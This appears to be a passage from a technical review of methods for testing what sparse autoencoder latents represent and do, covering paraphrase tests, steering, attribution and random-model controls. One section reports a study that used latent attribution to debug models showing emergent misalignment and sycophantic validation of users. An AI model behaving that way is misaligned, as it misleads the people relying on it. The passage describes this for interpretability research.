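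Huang and colleagues then changed the training to keep such latents above the cutoff. For each latent $i$ that is active on a text, they add a penalty based on its score $a_i(x')$ on the paraphrase $x'$:

$$\lambda \max\bigl(0,\; \gamma - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\bigr)$$

Here $B(x')$ summarises the scores of the latents just below the cutoff, $\gamma$ is the lead that the latent should have over them, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero once the lead reaches $\gamma$.

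On texts not used to choose these settings, the repair raised the sensitivity of the less common latents in GPT-2 by 8.8 percentage points, from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. Sensitivity rose by only 1.7 points in Qwen2.5 1.5B and fell by 0.8 points in Gemma 2 9B, where fewer texts had latents nearly tied at the cutoff. Even in GPT-2, the less common latents still failed to activate on nearly half of the paraphrases.

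A latent that stops firing on a paraphrase may be behaving correctly. For example, a latent for the word "alone" should stop firing when a paraphrase replaces that word with "by myself". A paraphrase test therefore suits labels about meaning better than labels about particular words, and a reader can use it to tell which kind of label a latent needs.

### Labels from decoder directions

All these methods start from text that activates the latent. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to write a label from the decoder direction alone. They add the direction to the model's activations while it reads a fixed prompt, and the model's later layers, finetuned for the task, turn the direction into a phrase. They trained the model on up to 48,000 latents with Neuronpedia labels that had passed a quality filter.

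The best version, based on Gemma 3 27B, agreed with Neuronpedia's labels for 52%, 56% and 81% of latents in three test sets. Before the extra training, the same model agreed on less than 3%. The 81% comes from a set of 200 latents with low index numbers, which the SAE's training had favoured, so the other two sets, with 1,000 latents each, better represent performance across the dictionary.

A new label can match the reference label and still be wrong, because the reference labels come from top examples and the trained model may have learned the labels' mistakes. When the two differ, the new label can be the better one. For one latent, Neuronpedia has "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the new label is "forever", which is always the strongest token in the latent's examples. Another latent fires on "guarana", "gucci" and "guillaume", and the new label is "gu- prefix".

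This makes the method most useful as a check on the label based on top examples. Once trained, it doesn't require searching a corpus, and if the two labels differ, the difference suggests what to test. For example, if the labels are "eternal states" and "forever", only the first predicts that the latent will activate on "everlasting", so typing one sentence with that word could be enough to choose between them.

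### A short protocol

A reader with one interesting latent can carry out a reasonable test in an afternoon.

1. **Set aside text before reading any examples.** Split the corpus by document, so that passages from one article don't end up on both sides. Delisle and Tan use separate sets of articles for writing and testing labels, with about 500,000 tokens in each.

2. **Write down the label and its predictions.** Include at least one case where the latent should stay off although the text looks similar.

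3. **Sample active passages across the whole spectrum.** Delisle and Tan divide the nonzero activations into quarters and draw from each. Check every passage for the concept without looking at the activation strength. Each quarter holds the same number of activations, so the average over equal samples estimates the overall specificity. If the samples come from equal intervals of strength instead, weight each interval by the number of activations in it.

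4. **Add near misses.** Use passages on which a neighbouring latent fires and this one does not, and write pairs that differ in a single respect. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, do this for image models with pairs of synthetic pictures that differ in exactly one attribute. For text, changing one word or moving the same word to a new setting often works.

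5. **Look for the concept without using the latent.** Search the held-out text for it, or have a language model write examples and paraphrases. The share on which the latent fires estimates its sensitivity. Look at which other latents fire on the misses, since they may cover the gap.

6. **Use a judge that did not write the label.** Delisle and Tan have two language models test each other's labels. Include a few random labels as well, to see what score a wrong label gets.

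7. **Report both numbers with the counts behind them.** If 45 of 50 passages fit, the specificity is 90%, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. If the results lead to a new label, test it on text that neither label has used.

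## Testing what a latent does inside the model

A label can pass every test on new text and still describe something the model never uses. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a minimal example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Suppose an activation contains the same number in two places, and later layers use only the second. A latent for the first copy would track the number perfectly, but removing that latent would leave the output unchanged. Reading more text could not reveal this, because the two copies are equal on every natural input. To find out which copy the model uses, a researcher has to change one without changing the other.

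### Three tests

The cheapest test is to read the logit panel, the list of tokens that the latent makes likelier. Ablation and steering instead change an activation $x$ while the model is running:

$$\text{ablation: } x \to x - z_i d_i \qquad\qquad \text{steering: } x \to x + c\, d_i$$

Ablation subtracts the latent's contribution, so it changes the activation only on text where the latent is active. Steering adds the latent's direction at a strength $c$ that the researcher chooses, often on text where the latent is off. Both leave the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

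For a latent labelled "errors in code", the tests could come out as follows.

| Test | If the label describes the latent's effect | If the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Likelier words | Words from error messages | Unrelated words or no clear group |
| Ablation on faulty code | The model predicts the error message less well, and other text about as well as before | Nothing changes, or the model gets worse at predicting something else |
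| Steering on correct code | The model acts as if the code had an error | Nothing changes, or the model changes the subject or writes nonsense |

An unexpected effect is stronger evidence against a label than a missing effect, which can have other causes. The logit panel leaves out everything that happens in later layers, and ablation may do nothing because other latents carry the same information. Steering can also fail because it uses the wrong sign. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a small test network in which one latent's direction pointed opposite to the property it matched. Steering with the wrong sign pushed the output below zero, where a ReLU cut it off, so the measured effect was exactly 0.

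### Steering the code-error latent

Templeton and colleagues labelled the code-error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet from the inputs that activate it, then tested whether it affected the output. When they set the latent to a high value on a correct program, the model reported an error that wasn't there. When they set it to a large negative value on a faulty program, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the bug. When they also added ">>>", which signals a new line of code, to the end of the faulty prompt, the model rewrote the code without the bug.

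These effects are independent evidence for the label. The SAE's training loss does not involve the model's output, so nothing in training encouraged them, and the researchers chose the label before they saw any steered text. If the latent only tracked some surface pattern in faulty programs, it would be a strange coincidence that raising its activation makes error messages appear and lowering it makes them disappear.

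The first two results don't rule out the alternative label "an error message is coming", since raising such a latent would also produce an error message and lowering it would prevent one. The rewritten code fits "errors in code" better, because lowering a latent for upcoming error messages would not obviously lead the model to correct the program. But Templeton and colleagues say this result is sensitive to prompt details, so it is modest evidence. The negative setting is also unnatural, because a latent's activity can't normally fall below zero, and a large negative value does more than switch the latent off.

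Templeton and colleagues got a similar result with the latent for functions that add numbers. When they switched it on for code with no addition, the model behaved as if the code required addition.

### Estimating the effect of every latent at once

Ablation takes one forward pass (one run of the model) per latent. That is fine for a latent that a reader has already found, but OpenAI typically uses SAEs with 2 million latents. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, by OpenAI researchers Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), therefore estimates each latent's effect with a method called attribution.

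They start with a prompt and a completion $C$ that shows some behaviour of interest. The loss $L$ is low if the model considers $C$ likely. The effect of latent $i$ at token $t$ of the prompt is the change in loss when they replace the amount of the latent's direction in the activation with its average amount:

$$\Delta L_{i,t} = L(\tilde{a}_t) - L(a_t), \qquad \tilde{a}_t = a_t - \bigl((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\bigr)\, d_i$$

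Here $\tilde{a}_t$ is the activation after the replacement, for a decoder direction of length one. If $\Delta L_{i,t}$ is positive, the model finds the completion less likely without the latent's direction, so the direction was helping to produce it. Computing this exactly would take a forward pass for each latent. Attribution approximates it by assuming that the loss changes along a straight line:

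$$\Delta L_{i,t} \approx \delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\bigr)$$

- $a_t$ is the model's activation at token $t$.
- $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction.
- $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over a large set of prompts, so $(a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i$ is how much more of the direction is present than usual.
- $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number in the activation increases. Its dot product with $d_i$ is the rate of change along the latent's direction.
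- The minus sign is there because ablation moves the activation back towards the average.

For example, suppose the activation extends 5 units further than usual along a latent's direction and each unit lowers the loss by 0.02. The attribution is −(−0.02) × 5 = 0.1. If the loss is the negative natural log of the completion's probability, removing the direction would make the completion about 10% less likely.

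The formula takes little compute because the gradient $g_t$ is the same for every latent. One backward pass from the loss to the activations gives the gradient at every token. Each latent then needs only two dot products per token.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the result over the tokens of the prompt, then subtract the same average for a second completion of that prompt, one without the behaviour. Anything both completions share, such as their topic, should mostly cancel out. They then average the differences over many pairs of completions.

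The straight-line assumption fails when the gradient changes a lot between the actual activation and the average. Suppose an output is an S-shaped (sigmoid) function of its input, and one latent supplies the whole input of 8. The output is 0.9997, and removing the latent would reduce it to 0.5. But the curve is almost flat at 8, so attribution predicts a fall of only 0.003. The formula also leaves out the SAE's encoder, so it measures the effect of a latent's direction, whether or not the latent itself is active.

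Attribution has agreed well with ablation in direct comparisons. In their case studies, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between the effects of ablation and a version of attribution that uses zero instead of the average. In one example, which they call somewhat cherry-picked, the prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Of the ten latents with the largest effects on the answer, eight were in the top ten by attribution, but only three were in the top ten by activity. The latent for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, was only the 70th most active.

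Guo and colleagues ran a larger test on four models. When ablating a latent changed the probability of the answer, attribution correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions from the statistical relationship between the latent's activity and the output were correct in only 17% to 35% of them. The gap is partly because the scoring counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The statistical method used only the last token, so it predicted no change for any latent that was active only earlier in the prompt.

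Guo and colleagues show that a latent's statistical rank did not match its effect on the model's answer to the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked latent had almost no effect. Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised the probability of "Turkish" from 34.9% to 40.3%, so that latent had been suppressing the correct answer.

### Two models that behaved badly

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried attribution on two models with known problems. OpenAI had fine-tuned the first to give inaccurate health information, and it had become misaligned in unrelated areas too, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers collected 35 pairs of completions, one misaligned and one aligned for each prompt, and took the 100 latents with the largest differences in attribution. The tokens closest to these latents' decoder directions included "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent"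 and "satan".

The second model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. For this model, the researchers used 148 pairs and again took the top 100 latents.

They then steered with each latent separately, lowering it in the misbehaving model and raising it in a well-behaved one. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the two models. In both case studies, more of the latents chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

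Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not find this surprising, since attribution is designed to estimate effects, while a difference in activity can easily be a side effect of training. For example, a latent for medical vocabulary might become more active in a model trained on health advice without causing misalignment. The steering results are still a useful check on attribution, because they come from newly sampled completions, not the ones used to compute the scores. Attribution also needs only one model, while comparing activity requires a second, similar model without the problem.

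### The "provocative" latent

The same latent ranked first by attribution in both case studies. Steering with it also pushed the well-behaved models towards bad behaviour more than steering with any other latent tested, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. But its top examples, the words it makes more likely and the text the models write when steered with it suggest three different labels.

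| Evidence | What it contains | Obvious label |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples from WebText, a collection of web pages | Long political arguments about policy, government and ideology | "Political argument" |
| Likelier words | "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable", "revolt" and "evil", but also "EVERYTHING", "embrace" and "unleash" | "Outrage" |
| Steered text | Aggressive, incendiary writing, often with violent or extreme rhetoric | "Incendiary rhetoric" |

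The researchers call it the "provocative" feature. GPT-5 wrote the descriptions of the top examples and the steered text.

"Political argument" is probably the worst of the three labels. It would lead a reader to expect more politics in the steered text, but the tone stands out more. It also does little to explain why the latent would make a model misaligned in general. Political arguments may be the top examples simply because they contain some of the most heated writing on the web.

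"Outrage" and "incendiary rhetoric" are better labels, but neither easily explains the second case study, because a model that agrees too readily with a user is not being aggressive. "Embrace" and "EVERYTHING" are not angry words either. A label such as "over-the-top language" would cover the heated arguments, the emphatic words and the extreme steered text, and could plausibly cover excessive agreement too. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's own description is similar: "provocative or over-the-top content".

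A few new inputs could help decide what the latent detects. A calm committee report on water policy should activate a latent for political argument but not one for over-the-top language. A gushing review of a blender should activate a latent for over-the-top language but not one for political argument, outrage or incendiary rhetoric. If the latent fires on the report and not on the review, "political argument" would be the right description of what it detects, even though that label describes the latent's effects poorly.

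### What strong steering can and can't show

Researchers often steer latents far beyond their natural activity. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when Templeton and colleagues set the bridge latent to ten times its highest observed value. Guo and colleagues found that attribution predicted the direction of steering effects for nearly all latents when they set them to their highest observed activity. At five times that level, most effects differed from the prediction by more than half. Steering at extreme values therefore gives little evidence of what a latent does in ordinary use.

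Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 latents related to social bias and politics in the same model. The model retained its general knowledge at steering factors between −5 and 5, but this knowledge fell sharply outside that range. Within the range, some effects did not match the latents' labels. Raising a latent for awareness of gender bias increased the model's age-bias score by 13%. A latent for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the latent for immigration increased them by only 3.9%.

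*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) suggests that interference could explain some of these side effects, because steering strongly along one latent's direction can also activate latents whose directions overlap with it.

A label can also be accurate at one steering strength and wrong at another. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied latents for disclaimers such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". They lowered one of these in Gemma 2 2B by about a quarter of the length of a typical activation. Disclaimers fell from 97% of answers to 61%, as a reader would expect from the label "AI self-disclaimer". But every answer now used a collective "we", up from 6%, which the label gives no reason to expect. The text was otherwise as varied as normal.

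In Qwen3 1.7B, raising a similar latent made disclaimers less common, and the model switched to a contemplative, philosophical voice. This case is weaker because only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition. A standard check for broken text flagged none of the 96, so steered text is worth reading in full.

**Random directions.** Steering a model strongly in almost any direction changes what it writes, so a change alone is not evidence that a latent's label is correct. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen in random directions, its topics changed and its vocabulary became about a third less varied. Steering with a real latent at the same strength reduced variety by the same amount. A fair test therefore has to compare the latent with random directions or random latents at the same strength, and check whether its effect is the kind the label predicts. For comparison, Dupre la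 Tour and Mossing mark the typical range of effects from random latents on their graphs.

Testing one latent at a time can also miss effects that appear only when several latents are suppressed together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three latents in Qwen that they could suppress individually without harming unrelated tasks. When they suppressed all three, a recipe for tomato soup listed its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+". Such filler codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions of similar total strength. Suppressing five other sets of three latents produced none in 360 answers, so the result depends on which latents are suppressed and not just on how many.

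An image classifier for aircraft gave a similar result. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, blurred the parts of each picture that most activated a latent, along with the area around them. This changed the predicted aircraft in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random areas. Setting the latent itself to zero never changed the prediction. The study tested only eight hand-picked latents, but it shows how a latent can mark important evidence without being essential to the decision. The blurred area probably also contained evidence that other latents represent.

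### Latents that detect and latents that drive

Some latents respond clearly to an input but have little effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures these two roles separately, using the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes most. A latent's input score is the share of its top-activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score measures how much steering with the latent raises the probability of a token on the list after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

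One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Steering with it has no clear effect at moderate strength, but at high strength the model repeats "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produces fluent sentences about hair.

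In a random sample of 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high mainly in the first half of the model, and output scores mainly in the last third. Many latents in the layers between scored low on both. These latents may still affect the output, because both scores rely on the list of promoted tokens, and a latent that acts through later layers may not have a meaningful list.

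The output score is useful for choosing latents to steer with. When Arad and colleagues kept only the latents that scored at least 0.1, average performance on a steering benchmark rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. These are gains of about 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold over their own unfiltered results. The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement because it compares the filtered results with lower ones that the benchmark's creators had published.

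A latent may affect the output differently in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this with Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They removed a latent in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed. Each context gives a vector of changes, and the average cosine similarity between these vectors measures how consistent the effect is.

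The researchers first studied latents that help Gemma 2 2B recall which country a city is in. In three SAEs, they had enough data for 7,715, 1,167 and 1,750 of these latents, but only 5, 14 and 6 had effects in a single stable direction. Between 14% and 36% had effects that varied in a few related ways. The counts depend on the researchers' cut-offs, and all three SAEs came from the same layer of one small model.

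This shows why a list of promoted words, or steering on one prompt, can give a poor idea of what a latent usually does. Unlike Guo and colleagues' comparison, it does not directly test whether a latent's activity predicts its effect.

A latent can be important to a task even if its effect on the output is inconsistent. In one task, the prompt assigned arbitrary labels to groups of words and the model had to apply them. Hoang and colleagues found nine latents in one SAE that were active on nearly all of these prompts. Removing all nine reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active latents left it at 93.6% on average. Yet none of the nine consistently pushed the output in one direction. This would make sense if they help the model look up a label, because the right answer is a different word each time. A good description of such a latent would name the operation,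 and researchers could test it by checking whether ablating the latent makes the model worse at that operation, whatever the right answer is.

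## Whether the concept belongs to the model, the data or the autoencoder

Coherent top examples can have three sources. The model may have learned the concept during training. The text may contain a regularity, such as a repeated word, that would show up in the activations of almost any network. Or the pattern may come from the SAE, which has to sort activations into a list of latents whether or not they fall into natural groups. To tell these apart, researchers replace the trained model or part of the SAE with random numbers and see what kinds of latents they still get. They also retrain the SAE and check which latents reappear.

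### Models that have learned nothing

Bricken and colleagues ran a control of this kind on their one-layer model. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix, which destroys what the model had learned but keeps the same values, and trained an SAE on the resulting activations. Many latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX documents or computer code, and the researchers could not find interpretations that made much sense. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

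Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite result in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each. In this table, an embedding is the list of numbers with which the model first represents a token.

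| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised | Every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same, but with the trained embeddings kept |
| Step 0 | Every weight, as it was before Pythia's training began |
| Control | Only the embeddings, with fresh noise each time a token appears |

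For each SAE, a language model labelled 100 randomly chosen latents, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped too much to tell them apart, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained version.

The examples from the random models explain a lot of this. One latent in a re-randomised Pythia fires on the token "Stark" in a notice about an orchestra in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in a reference to Tony Stark. Others fire on "papers", "tasks" or "small". Each latent's top examples are consistent, but only because they share a token.

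A random network can produce such latents because it still gives each token the same embedding every time. Suppose that an embedding is a sum of a few directions from a large stock, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

An SAE can still recover the short list $z$, because only the directions have changed. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve this structure and may even strengthen it. They leave open which effect matters more in a language model. In the control, a token has no fixed embedding, so the SAE has nothing consistent to recover.

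The two studies largely agree that an SAE finds mostly single-token latents in a random model, but they measured different things. Bricken and colleagues looked at what kind of latents they got. Heap and colleagues' main result is an average label score, and a latent for one word can score very well because it is easy to describe.

Heap and colleagues also measured how varied each latent's tokens are, using entropy:

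$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of the latent's activity, across its top examples, that falls on token $v$. The entropy is 0 if the latent fires on only one token, and about 3 if its activity is spread evenly over 20 tokens. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but tended to be lower in the random models and did not rise in this way. The trained models also had some latents that fired on a wide range of tokens and had a good label, while the random models had few. These latents in the trained models are the best candidates for something the model learned.

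Few readers can train an SAE on a copy of the model with random weights, but they can partly test whether a concept belongs to the model by comparing a latent's response to the same token in different contexts. The code-error latent, for example, responds to a misspelling in a program but not to the same misspelling in walking directions, so it can't be tracking only the token. Random mixing of nearby words could still separate one such pair by chance, so several pairs are much better evidence than one.

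### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and made part of the SAE random instead. They tested three variants on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns normally.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder rows are random and never change, so the SAE learns only the decoder and the level at which each latent switches on.
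- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They compared these with ordinary SAEs on reconstruction and on two standard benchmarks. In sparse probing, a classifier detects a known concept, such as the language of a text, from the single best latent. In causal editing, they swap latent values between two subjects, such as Paris and Tokyo, and check that one fact changes while the others stay the same. These are the results for one common design, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma.

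| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

GPT-4o mini labelled 200 randomly chosen latents and scored the quality of the labels by detection, using 100 passages per latent. Its average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. One latent from the frozen variants received the label "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", and a reader could not tell from that label that the dictionary was partly random.

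But the soft-frozen decoder is the least random of the three variants. A direction $d$ with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start $r$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Training can choose $u$ freely, so every latent can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction that matters to the model. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start is almost certain never to fall within 0.8 of a given concept's direction, which is correct, but a latent does not need to be that close to respond to the concept. The encoder, which decides when a latent fires, is also free to learn in this variant.

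The frozen encoder is a better test of browsing, because each of its latents responds to a fixed random direction. About 30% of its latents had a label score above 0.7. This fits the earlier finding that the top sentences for random directions in BERT often shared a theme. A random direction can therefore produce a coherent set of examples fairly often, though much less often than a trained latent does.

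The claim that the frozen variants "match" trained SAEs is also a little strong. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 comparisons of sparse probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing. But the gaps were often small. Tightening the soft-frozen limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

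Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs, and the evidence supports that reading. A dictionary can have a high average score without having found the model's own concepts, but a low-scoring baseline is not a reason to dismiss a particular latent that has passed its own tests.

Their other experiment is more worrying for anyone looking for rare concepts. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK design recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The test is hard, since 100 dimensions leave far less room to keep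 the directions apart than a real model has, but it shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while missing nearly all the rare directions.

### Whether the same latents come back

If a latent is an accident of one training run, it should not appear in another. Bricken and colleagues matched latents between their two separately trained one-layer models and found a median correlation in activity of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Correlations were higher for the latents they studied most closely, at 0.91 for Arabic script, 0.92 for DNA and 0.85 for base64.

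This makes it unlikely that the typical latent is a fluke of one SAE. It is weaker evidence about whether the concept belongs to the model or the data, because both models had the same architecture and training corpus.

Later studies got worse results on what should be an easier test, in which they kept the model fixed and changed only the SAE's random starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and decoder direction both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single latent in the other SAE. By this measure, two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared only 30% of them. Two SAEs trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 latents each, shared 42%. Even across nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match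 in any of the others.

Latents without a match had lower label scores on average, but some were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. The latent paired with it in the second SAE responded to something unrelated. A reader who browses only one SAE will therefore miss interpretable latents that another run would have found, so training a second SAE is a reasonable way to look for more.

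Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a similar decoder direction. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% recurred in 5% or fewer. More training reduced the second group, but it still included about 8% of latents after 10 billion tokens.

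The two groups had different labels. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for latents that rarely recurred and 11% of those for latents that nearly always did. For the word "phrase", the shares were 4% and 32%. GPT-5 could identify a latent's group from its label alone with 88% accuracy. A latent whose label describes a fragment of a word may therefore be less likely to appear in another SAE.

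Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that rarely recur still cover, taken together, much the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not just noise. Each SAE divides that region differently. For example, one SAE could rebuild the circle of months from latents pointing at January, April, July and October, and another from latents pointing at February, May, August and November. Both would capture the time of year equally well, but a reader would get a different list of labels from each. In an artificial dataset where 20 of the true directions lay in one plane, latents in that plane recurred only about 25% of the time, while those for the other directions nearly always recurred.

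Recurrence also distinguished a trained model from a random one, which label scores could not do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that recurred reliably collapsed, although many latents still had high label scores. This is slightly surprising, since latents for single tokens ought to be easy to find again. One possible reason is that these SAEs had only 16,384 latents for GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, so each run may have produced latents for a different set of tokens.

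Recurrence scores also need a baseline, and *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends comparing each one with the score for random dictionaries. It reports that, when training is short, reconstruction can seem to have stopped improving while the similarity between decoder directions from different runs is still within 1.5% of the level expected by chance. A cut-off of 0.7 is well above chance, because the closest match to a given direction among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.15.

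### Whether there is one correct list

Many researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would recover a single correct list of a model's concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its items can't be broken down further). They tested for completeness and atomicity.

One way to test whether a smaller SAE is complete is to add latents to it from a larger SAE, one at a time. If a latent repeats something the smaller SAE already represents, the reconstruction should get worse because the same contribution is counted twice. In this test, many latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information, not just describing it more coarsely.

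To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE broke many latents into meaningful parts. A latent for Einstein, for example, was partly a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations, as it does in feature splitting. A small SAE might represent a blue square with one latent for the colour and one for the shape, while a larger one can have a single "blue square" latent. The researchers advise trying several sizes and picking the one that suits the task.

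In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend a version of the original hope. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed set, and that texts combine these directions freely and in varying strengths. They prove that no well-behaved dictionary can reconstruct all the activations with fewer than $K$ latents at a time, and that any dictionary smaller than the set of directions must sometimes use at least $2K$.

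This result applies to the blue square example unless "blue" and "square" always appear in the same proportion. If one activation can contain two parts blue to one part square and another the reverse, a single "blue square" latent can't reconstruct both activations. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how independently concepts vary in strength inside real models, which neither paper measures directly.

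The theory also predicts that larger SAEs keep the latents of smaller ones and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to about 131,000 latents. Around 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger one. They also trained SAEs on different collections of text, and between 26% and 59% of latents matched across each pair. For principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most, the median match was 1%. So the choice of corpus greatly affects which latents an SAE learns, though many latents do not depend on it.

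Peng and colleagues' results suggest that some splitting is avoidable and may result partly from allowing too few active latents per text. As the dictionary grew, the best latent for texts beginning with "a" got worse, as narrower latents took over, and then recovered in the largest SAEs. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs more active latents per text.

These findings conflict less with the low overlap in Llama than they seem to, because the two studies compared different kinds of latents. Peng and colleagues checked whether the latents of a small dictionary, which tend to be for common concepts, reappear in bigger ones. Paulo and Belrose compared two large dictionaries, which contain many rare latents, and required both the encoder and the decoder to match. Common concepts probably recur while rare ones often don't, which is a problem for browsing because the surprising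 finds tend to be rare. It is also uncertain how far results from embedding models apply to the middle layers of a model that generates text.

### What each SAE design can miss

All these comparisons are between SAEs of the same or very similar design, so they can't reveal a bias that the design introduces. Recurrence can even be misleading, because two runs can produce the same latents when both fail to capture the same things. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, only 0.3% of the latents in a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty rarely recurred, compared with about 10% for TopK at similar sparsity, but the ReLU SAE also explained less of the variance.

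Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, work out what each design takes for granted. For a latent to respond to one concept only, the region of activation space where it fires has to match the region that the concept occupies. The shape of the firing region depends on the encoder:

| Design | Where a latent fires | What it assumes about concepts | What it tends to miss |
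|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest | Concepts with curved or two-sided boundaries |
| TopK | Where its score is among the $k$ highest | Concepts point at different angles and all need the same number of latents | Concepts that need more or fewer latents than others |

JumpReLU is a version of ReLU in which each latent has its own learned threshold. A latent of either kind has a flat boundary, so it cannot pick out only the middle of a range. Suppose a model stores a quantity along one direction, and a concept corresponds to values between 2 and 3. A ReLU latent that switches on at 2 as the quantity rises will still be on at 5. Its top examples would all have extreme values, so a reader would never see the concept.

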